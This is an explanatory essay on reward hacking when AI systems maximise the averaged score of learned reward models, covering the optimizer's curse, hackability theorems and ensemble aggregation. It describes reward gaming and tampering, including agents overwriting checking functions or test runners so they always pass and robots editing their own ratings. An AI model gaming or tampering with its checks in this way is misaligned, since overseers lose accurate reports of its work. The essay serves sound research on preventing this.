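# Reward hacking when an AI is rewarded with the expectation of a learned value model

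## What does it mean to reward an AI with the expectation of a learned value model?

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the score an AI system receives without doing what its designers wanted. In older examples, people wrote the scoring rule by hand. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust, for instance, tips the dust out and collects it again. Large language models often learn instead from a second model, which is trained on human or AI judgements to estimate how good each answer is. The language model learns to produce answers that get high estimates. These estimates are uncertain, and designers usually reduce them to one number by averaging or adding. If the result goes wrong, the estimates may be mistaken, or the averaging may have discarded something that mattered.

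### Reward, value and what people actually want

Suppose Ana buys a kitchen robot to cook dinner for herself and her son Ben. The robot is the *agent*, the system that chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything the robot has done and observed so far. Every so often the robot receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy so that the robot collects more of it.

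Reward concerns the present moment, while a *value function* estimates the total reward to come from a given situation. Buying groceries on Monday earns the robot no reward and costs a little money, but a full fridge has a high value because it can lead to a week of good dinners. People act on both reward and value at once, which makes their choices hard to interpret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees its user choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and be thinking of her health, and the choice alone doesn't show which. In the second case, the helpful thing would be to find her a healthier ice cream.

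*True value* is how good the dinners are by the standard Ana has in mind, which includes taste, nourishment, cost and nobody falling ill. The robot does not observe true value directly. It observes a *proxy reward*, the number that training maximises, which may come from a human rating, an AI judge or a program that checks something. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it does not rank outcomes in the same order as true value. A proxy that adds ten points to every dinner does no harm because it keeps the order, but one that ranks burnt lasagne above decent soup will teach the robot to make burnt lasagne instead of decent soup.

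### Why designers learn the score instead of writing it

Ana could try to write the reward herself, giving points for each vegetable and deducting some for each euro spent and each minute late, but cooking is hard to score with a formula like this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives nearly the same example. A reward for scrambling an egg would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear how to construct that function.

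Even a careful hand-written reward covers only the situations its writer imagined. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer expects lawns and dirt paths, and who rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. If the robot then encounters lava, it may drive straight in, because the reward has no term for lava. In Ana's kitchen, the unforeseen situation might be a guest with a nut allergy.

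People can fairly easily look at a finished dinner and say whether they like it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that humans are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it, and this is the main reason for learning an evaluation from examples. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme on this idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A *reward model* learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and an agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning (training by reward). They explicitly assume that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The exception they give is a bare yes-or-no question, where checking the answer is no easier than answering unless the user also asks for an explanation.

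Designers usually gather the feedback as comparisons. Ana sees two dinners and picks one. The reward model then has to turn a pile of such picks into a score r for any dinner at all, including dinners nobody has compared. The link between scores and picks is the logistic choice formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(Ana prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two dinners have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring dinner a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. If the current scores give the dinner Ana picked a 90% chance, the penalty is small (−ln 0.9,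 about 0.1). If they give it 10%, the penalty is about 2.3, and the fitting procedure raises that dinner's score relative to the other's. For language models, engineers commonly build the reward model by replacing a pretrained model's final output layer with a part that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons don't set a zero point. A dinner that scores 4 is better than one that scores 3, but it isn't necessarily good.

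The method needs little human time, which explains much of its appeal. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model estimated the reward for the rest.

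A *value model* is any learned estimate of true value. Examples include a reward model, an AI judge that grades dinners against a checklist, a value function, and a set of probabilities over the things Ana might want.

### Where the average comes in

Write x for an output, which might be a dinner or an answer to a question, and V(x) for its value as the value model estimates it. Because the estimate is uncertain, V(x) has several possible values with a weight on each. The agent receives the expectation, which is the weighted average:

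r(x) = E[V(x)]

Quite different things can stand inside those brackets.

A learned value model can be a set of hypotheses about what true value is. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of a single one (quoted in the LessWrong entry *value learning*). A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The agent keeps a probability for each function, revises those probabilities as it observes more, and calculates an expected value over the whole pool. The revised probabilities are called the *posterior*. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) write the value of a state s as Σ C(u) u(s), summed over utility functions u, where C(u) is the agent's probability that u is the true one. If Ana's robot believes there is a 70% chance that Ben loves curry (worth 10) and a 30% chance that he can't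 stand it (worth −10), curry earns an expected reward of 7 − 3 = 4.

Another is an *ensemble*, several value models that score the same output. Christiano and colleagues trained each member of theirs on a different random resample of the human comparisons, put the members' scores on a common scale and averaged them. If three reward models give Thursday's risotto 5, 6 and 10, the robot receives 7. Averaging protects less against reward hacking if the models make the same mistakes. A variant that needs only one model is to ask an AI judge the same question several times and average its verdicts; *RAR^2* (2026) studies rewards of this type.

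Designers also add scores across goals and across people. When an AI judge grades an answer criterion by criterion, the default is to sum or average the scores, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that even with equal weights, the criteria on which the judge separates good answers from bad most sharply dominate the total. Adding across people can happen implicitly, when one reward model learns from the choices of many annotators. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard fit treats the annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) identifies the resulting rule as the Borda count, a voting method. In the simplest case, a plain average, if Ana gives the fish 9 and Ben gives it 1, the robot receives 5.

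Finally, a reinforcement learning agent maximises the expected value of a sum of rewards over future steps. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this sum with a discount factor γ of at least 0 and less than 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, and the one after that γ² times. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, the seventh dinner in a row counts for about 53% of the first.

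These averages are all calculated in much the same way, but their weights mean different things. Probabilities over hypotheses are beliefs, which evidence can show to be wrong. Equal weights on an ensemble are at best a rough approximation of beliefs. Someone has to decide how much Ben's opinion about dinner should count relative to Ana's, and no amount of data about dinners will reveal the correct weight. Someone also has to choose the discount factor. So "the expectation of the value model" covers some averages that could in principle be right or wrong and others that are closer to policy choices.

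### Reward gaming and reward tampering

More precisely, *reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers true value or fails to raise it. The term doesn't imply intent, since training reinforces whatever behavior scored well. Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into two types.

In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits errors in the scoring process without interfering with it. Suppose Ana made her comparisons from photographs, and dinners with a pretty garnish tended to win. A robot that hides undercooked rice under parsley is gaming the reward model. In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that produces the score. The robot might edit the file that holds Ana's ratings. Leike and colleagues list the parts an agent could interfere with: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model uses, the code that runs it, and the memory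 that holds the reward. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that modifies its own sensors so that they always register a win.

Reward gaming and reward tampering need different fixes. A more accurate reward model gives an agent fewer errors to exploit, though Joar Skalse and colleagues have proved that almost no informative proxy is entirely safe. But accuracy doesn't stop an agent from editing the file that determines its reward. Designers have to prevent tampering by securing the software, the hardware and the feedback itself. Leike and colleagues thought the tampering examples of their time were somewhat contrived. They called gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their own approach, because nobody knew whether better reward models would overcome it in practice.

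Tampering looks less contrived now that language models write and run code. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, collected 92,761 examples from eleven public datasets and gave reward tampering its own category, which includes cases such as an agent overwriting a checking function so that it always returns a pass. Their categories do not quite match the older ones. They put modified tests under "evaluation gaming" and a patched test runner under "environment exploitation", though both look like tampering by Leike and colleagues' criterion. The categories still reflect a real difference. When Quan and colleagues asked language models to spot hacking in transcripts, the four stronger models with full results were right on 98 to 100% of the tampering examples, against 79 to 92% for evaluation gaming, probably because a rewritten grader leaves clearer traces than an answer without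 substance.

### What a single number discards

Suppose the robot is choosing between two dinners, and each has five scores on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Dinner | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Wild mushroom pie | 9, 9, 9, 9, −6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean, is about ten times as large for the pie as for the other dinner. But r(x) = 6 for both, so the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer either.

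The meaning of the −6 depends on where the five scores came from. If they come from five equally likely hypotheses, there is a one in five chance that these are the wrong sort of mushroom, and Ana would want the robot to ask. If they come from five reward models, either the model that gave the −6 is faulty or the other four fail to account for something, and someone should investigate. If they come from five guests, four will enjoy the evening and the fifth needs a different dish. If they come from five consecutive evenings, with no discounting, the week was good overall despite one bad night, and perhaps nothing needs to be done.

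Discarding the spread is right if the scores measure true value exactly and the probabilities are accurate. In that case, the −6 already accounts for how bad a poisoned evening would be, and indifference between soup and pie is correct. But a learned value model doesn't guarantee either condition.

The same loss occurs in working systems. An answer that an AI judge consistently says meets half of its criteria averages 0.5, and so does an answer for which the judge's repeated verdicts on every criterion are evenly split. *RAR^2* had a judge repeat its verdicts during training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and found that criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the learning signal. A single round of verdicts could not have revealed this. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues measured the spread across their ensemble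 and used it to decide which pairs of clips to show people next, but the agent's reward was still the mean.

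## Why does maximising estimated value favour the model's mistakes?

Suppose Ana's robot considers 100 possible dinners. A reward model scores each one, and the robot cooks the dinner with the highest score. Engineers call this procedure *best-of-N*, where N is the number of candidates. A dinner can score highest because it is good, because the model overrates it, or for both reasons. So the winner's score is probably too high, even if the model underrates dinners just as often as it overrates them.

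### The optimizer's curse

A dinner's score is its true value plus an error. We assume that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so 0 stands for an average dinner. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score among 100 dinners averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55.

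Value and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each contributes half of any given total. The winning dinner's score is made up of about 1.77 in true value and 1.77 in error.

More generally, let true value have variance a² and the error variance b², and let m(K) be the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Then:

- average winning score = m(K) × √(a² + b²)
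- average true value of the winner = m(K) × a² / √(a² + b²)
- average overestimate = m(K) × b² / √(a² + b²)

| Candidates (K) | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

For large K, m(K) grows roughly like √(2 log K), where log is the natural logarithm. The chance that a normal draw exceeds some level t falls about as fast as e^(−t²/2). The highest of K draws should be near the level that only one draw in K exceeds, and solving K × e^(−t²/2) = 1 gives t = √(2 log K). This growth is slow, and going from 100 candidates to a million doesn't quite double the overestimate. The overestimate can grow much faster if the errors have heavier tails.

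The name *optimizer's curse* comes from a 2006 paper by two decision analysts, James Smith and Robert Winkler. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each truly worth 0, and the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 options, the overestimate is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong essay on the paper.

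*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) goes through Smith and Winkler's proof that the highest-scoring option's true value is, on average, no higher than its score. The proof assumes that each option's score is right on average, but it doesn't require normal distributions. The truly best option's score averages its true value, and the highest score is at least as high as that option's score. The highest-scoring option's true value can't exceed the truly best option's, so on average it can't exceed the highest score either.

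The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the rest. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports the disappointment for three options as the gap between their true values grows. It is 0.54 when the gap is one standard deviation of the error, and 0.07 when the gap is three, where the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, so the curse is more persistent than first reported. A language model that chooses among thousands of similar answers is probably closer to the case with no gap.

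Ana gets a dinner worth 1.77 instead of an average one worth 0, and looking at more candidates makes the dinner even better, so this is not yet reward hacking. She only overestimates how good the dinner will be. If she halved every score, her expectations would be correct and the robot would cook the same dinner.

The choice itself can be wrong when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate on the lid. One box is marked 50, with almost no error. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their estimates have large errors, each the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60. Anyone who picks the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

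Machine learning makes this worse because it searches so widely. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) study systems that learn which treatment to give each person. They warn that optimisation can exploit a model's prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data, and that flexible policies make the problem much worse. Checking the chosen policy on fresh data removes the exaggeration from the estimate but doesn't improve the policy.

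### The case for maximising the expectation

A good reply to this is that the raw score was a noisy measurement of true value, not an expectation of it, and the robot treated the measurement as exact.

The expectation of true value given the evidence is the *posterior mean*. In the example with equal variances it is half the raw score. Suppose the robot calculates the posterior mean of every dinner and cooks the one with the highest. Its choice depends only on the scores. Given any particular set of scores, the expected true value of the chosen dinner is, by definition, its posterior mean. Since this is true for every possible set of scores, it is also true on average:

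E[true value of the winner] = E[posterior mean of the winner]

The robot predicts that the dinner will be worth 1.77, and on average it is. With a million candidates, the robot predicts 3.44, and Ana's dinner is worth 3.44 on average. The average result matches the prediction however many candidates the robot searches, and no other rule that uses the same scores does better on average.

Another commenter on the LessWrong essay quotes Smith and Winkler, who called this a matter of proper conditioning. The raw scores are unbiased given the true values, but when the robot chooses, it knows the scores, not the true values. It therefore needs estimates that are unbiased given the scores, as posterior means are.

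Using posterior means also addresses the gold coins problem. If true value and error are normally distributed around 0, with variances a² and b², the posterior mean is the raw score times a² / (a² + b²). Suppose true value has variance 1. A familiar pasta scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, so its posterior mean is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. An experimental jellyfish salad scores 4 with an error variance of 4, so its posterior mean is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The pasta therefore has the higher posterior mean, despite its lower raw score.

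One way to obtain the variances is hierarchical modelling, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole group of options and pulls each estimate towards the group's average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one a year later, *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

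The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about goals. *AISC team report*, by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, considers an agent with an "ideal" set of probabilities over utility functions, which reflects all the available information about what people want. Maximising expected utility would then be the best the agent could do with what it knew, because the probabilities would already allow for any overestimate. The chosen action might still turn out badly.

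An agent that maximises an expectation over correct beliefs does not systematically gain from error. But an ordinary reward model does not produce such an expectation, because it is a single best-fitting hypothesis and does not average over the others that fit nearly as well. Comparisons can also leave parts of the scoring function undetermined, as Liu and colleagues point out. For example, if no two dinners that Ana compared differed in salt, her choices contain no information about how much salt is too much.

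### What has to be wrong

An agent can therefore gain from errors on average only if its supposed posterior mean is too high for the outputs it chooses. This can happen in several ways.

The prior may be wrong. Suppose the robot assumes that the true values of dinners have variance 1, but the variance is actually 0.25. The errors have variance 1, as the robot assumes. The best of 100 raw scores now averages 2.80. The robot halves it and predicts 1.40, but only a fifth of the score reflects true value, so the dinner is worth 0.56 on average.

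The noise model may be wrong instead. If true value has variance 1 but the errors have variance 3, the winning score averages 5.01. The robot again halves that score and predicts 2.51, but the dinner is worth 1.25.

In both cases the winner is still better than an average dinner, because the errors are equally large for every dinner and the ranking doesn't change. However, if the robot underestimates the noise only for jellyfish, it will trust high estimates for jellyfish too much and cook it too often.

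The most difficult case is when none of the robot's hypotheses is correct. For example, they might all score dinners from photographs, with no term for whether the rice is cooked. More photographs will then only shift probability from one wrong hypothesis to another. Averaging the hypotheses doesn't help either, because they all make the same mistake about the rice.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the optimizer's curse, partly for this reason. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The discussion under the post is largely about whether the true utility function is among the hypotheses at all. Even if it is, it may have little weight, and an agent that optimises the average across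 hypotheses hard enough could do badly on the true function in order to do well on many wrong ones.

One commenter replied that an uncertain agent would ask the overseer, because a question is very useful when some plausible utility function gives a plan a very low score. I think this is correct but incomplete. Asking has drawbacks, and some hypotheses may predict the same answer to every question the overseer can answer. Demski's objection concerns what the agent does after it runs out of useful questions.

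The same discussion considers *calibration*, a weaker requirement than a correct posterior. Estimates are calibrated if nobody can improve them by systematically moving them up or down. If outputs with an estimate above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner would lower those estimates, and the top choices would then be the outputs at about 0.989. But the learner needs to see enough such cases to learn this correction, so it can't reliably correct extreme estimates that it has hardly ever encountered.

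The *AISC team report* points out that the best actions usually lie outside the region where designers have much data about true value, so the search leaves that region and the agent has to rely on prior assumptions about how trustworthy the proxy is. The robot can exploit an error only if the model overrates an output that the search can reach, and by enough for that output to win. Overrating a dinner that the robot can't cook has no effect. If the model underrates a good dinner, Ana misses out on it, but the robot has nothing to exploit.

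### A proxy that fails at its maximum

Gans (2026) gives a small example of this in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. A language model can answer a prompt in three ways. Each answer has an acceptability, which is the probability that it is good enough, and a spurious feature that the reward model has mistakenly learned to reward. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious feature.

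| Answer | Probability before training | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average acceptability is 0.743. The reward is highest for C, the worst answer, but it would still look good to a designer who tested it on a sample of ordinary answers. A and B make up 98% of what the model produces, and the reward correctly ranks A above B. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88.

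Training usually includes a *KL penalty*, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, here the untrained model. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Training with a smaller λ optimises the reward more strongly. Putting Gans's numbers into this formula gives the following.

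| λ | Probability of C | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Gentle optimisation works well because it mostly replaces B with A. C beats A by only 0.02, which starts to matter only when λ is also small. The reward keeps rising as λ falls, but below a λ of about 0.008 the trained model is worse than the untrained one.

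Best-of-N also selects C whenever C appears in the batch, which happens in 18% of batches of ten and 87% of batches of a hundred.

Gans also proves that if the reward equals the acceptability, this kind of training never lowers average acceptability, however small λ is. The damage in the example therefore comes entirely from the spurious feature, rather than from the optimisation. Acceptability is the expected value, given what is known about the answer, of a score that is 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it is not, so this result is another case of the posterior-mean defence.

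### Almost every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalise the question of whether a designer could find a simplified reward for which this can't happen. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and a policy change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

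In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If each room is either cleaned or not, a proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth twice as much. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the proxy as long as together they matter no more than any single thing that remains.

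That condition is already demanding, and it is no longer enough once the robot can act at random. The proxy that ignores only the kitchen was safe before, but it now becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, averages 0.1 points a day on this proxy, while a robot that cleans the kitchen every day averages 0. Their true values are 0.1 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

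Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose their actions at random), an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and the agent can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction by adjusting its probabilities. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But for a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

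The theorem concerns whether a bad move exists, not how bad it is. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen. This proxy is also hackable, but no change that raises it can lower the true value by more than a hundredth of a room. The definition of hackability is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true value, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

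They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that nobody can safely optimise them without further checks. They advise using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. This seems sensible to me, although the theorem alone supports only the claim that learned rewards are hackable. Whether a particular proxy is dangerous depends on the size of its errors and on which policies training is likely to produce.

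The theorem is also consistent with the defence of expectations, because Skalse and colleagues hold one true reward fixed, while the defence averages over everything that might be true, given the evidence. Ana's robot thought that Ben would probably love curry. If he can't stand it, serving curry raises the proxy and lowers true value, which makes the proxy hackable. But if the robot's probabilities are correct, that was just bad luck, and serving curry in situations like this one will raise true value on average.

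### Which errors training actually finds

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, look at the path that training takes. They study policy gradient methods, the main way of training language models by reinforcement learning, and sort reward errors by their effect on true value during training. In their simplest setting, each output has a number called a logit, which determines its probability, and training changes the logit at a rate of

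(current probability of the output) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Some errors are harmless. If a bad output gets a reward that is too high but still below the policy's initial average, training will generally not make it more likely. An error on a very improbable output also has little effect, because training raises the probability of such outputs slowly. In Gans's example, the logit of A initially rises about 19 times as fast as that of C. A policy trained this way could spend a long time producing A, the answer people want, before it came close to maximising its reward.

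That protection is temporary, because Shang and colleagues' guarantee that the error stays negligible holds only if the output's initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The guarantee is therefore a much weaker reason to expect little trouble from rare mistakes in a long training run than in a short one.

Other errors help training. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and is very unlikely at first, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and is more likely, and everything else has −1. A policy trained on the true rewards moves towards the mediocre output and gets stuck there, because by then the average reward is nearly 0.8 and the best output has become even rarer. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily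 long time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

Some harmful errors give a bad output the highest reward, which is the familiar case. Others give a bad output a middling reward, which can slow training just as the mediocre output did, without causing reward hacking in the usual sense.

The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave half a point for each instruction, and a strict reward gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at first, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the strict reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.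 In some exceptions partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed, so the results don't show that partial credit is worse in general.

If errors differ this much, the usual measure of a reward model, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly, is a poor guide to what will happen when a policy optimises it. Shang and colleagues designed a version that does not count a wrong ranking as an error when all the rejected outputs score below the policy's current average. They tested it by training four language models with 13 different reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in true value better than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The experiments used the score of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true value, so an answer that both models overrated would have counted as an improvement.

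## Does averaging several value models remove the errors an agent can exploit?

If one reward model overrates parsley, Ana could train ten models and reward the robot with the average of their scores. If only one of the ten overrates parsley, adding it now increases the robot's reward by a tenth as much as before. Averaging works well against mistakes that the models make independently, but it does not help when all ten make the same mistake. It also gives the robot no reason to be careful when the models disagree.

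### Why doubt about the reward changes nothing

Suppose the robot has several hypotheses about true value. Hypothesis h has probability P(h) and assigns the reward r_h(s) to a situation s. For a plan that leads through situations s₁, s₂ and so on, the expected total reward is

Σ P(h) × [r_h(s₁) + r_h(s₂) + …] = r̄(s₁) + r̄(s₂) + …

where r̄(s) = Σ P(h) r_h(s) is the mean reward function. Both sides add up the same numbers in a different order. So an agent that maximises expected reward over a thousand hypotheses chooses the same plan as an agent that is certain r̄ is correct. This holds only if the agent learns nothing more about the reward on the way. A robot that could ask Ana a question might gain by asking if it was uncertain, but not if it was sure.

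Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced this problem when they designed a robot to be wary of lava. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the designer's written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot considers many candidates for the true reward. A candidate is probable if the written reward would have led to behaviour that the candidate scores highly on the terrain the designer had in mind. That terrain had grass but no lava, so the robot learns a lot about the reward for grass but nothing about the reward for lava, because a candidate that heavily punishes lava fits the evidence exactly as well as one that rewards it.

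But a robot that maximises the expectation makes no use of this knowledge. Suppose its candidates assign a square of lava values of −10, 0 and 10, with equal probability, and a detour lowers the total by 2. The average value of lava is 0, so the robot drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot draw a sample of candidates and plan for the worst one instead. Lava then counts as −10, and the robot takes the detour. In their simulations, this robot mostly avoided lava, even when it had to work from raw sensor readings without a lava detector.

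The same method prevented a simple kind of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square during training, but on the test map one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for the lava. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target.

### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

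Designers who use an ensemble have similar options. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three aggregation rules:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus c times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

A single model that overrates an output raises the mean. The minimum overrates an output only if every model does. The variance penalty falls somewhere between the two, and the designer has to choose its weight, c.

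Unlike ranking by the mean, ranking by the minimum also depends on each model's zero point, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose one model gives the soup 2 and the pie 6, and another gives the soup 4 and the pie 1. The soup has the higher minimum (2 against 1). Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores wouldn't change the choices it predicts Ana will make, but the pie would then have the higher minimum (6 against 2). The pie's mean is half a point higher than the soup's in both cases.

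Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem with their robot and tried several reference points. Giving the robot's average behaviour on the training map a score of zero worked best in their tests, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

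### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single expression. Let p be the probabilities that the designer assigns to the possible rewards r of an output. Imagine an opponent who wants to make the expected reward low and may replace p with other probabilities Q. The opponent pays for this in proportion to the KL divergence, the same measure of distance that the KL penalty uses. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

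r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖p) }

The opponent's best choice is to multiply each probability by e^(−r/β), which shifts weight towards low rewards, and then rescale. Call the result Q*, and let Z = E[e^(−r/β)] be the number that rescales it. Substituting p = Q* × Z × e^(r/β) into the expression gives, for any Q,

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖p) = −β log Z + β × KL(Q‖Q*)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

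r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the penalty lets the opponent change almost nothing, so r̃ approaches the mean. When β is close to 0, changes are barely penalized, so the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score and r̃ approaches the minimum. In between, r̃ is approximately the mean minus variance/(2β), and exactly that if the reward is normally distributed. The variance penalty is therefore the same rule with c = 1/(2β).

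The formula has an optimistic counterpart. Hahami and colleagues start from the factor e^(r/β) by which the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability. If we average this factor over the possible rewards, instead of averaging the rewards themselves, the output is treated as if its reward were

β log E[e^(r/β)]

This is never below the mean, because the exponential function curves upwards, so a possible reward above the mean adds more to the average than one equally far below it takes away. Uncertainty about an output's reward therefore makes the output more attractive.

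Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model, on the assumption that e^(r/β) is the probability that the output is "optimal". An agent that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the mean reward, because expectation is linear. So adding a bonus or a deduction for uncertainty requires a further assumption.

For example, suppose eight of ten models give a suspect output a score of 1 and the other two give it 0. All ten give a plain output 0.7. The suspect output has the higher mean (0.8) but the lower minimum (0). Its effective reward depends on β:

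| β | Pessimistic formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Optimistic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 | 0.99 |

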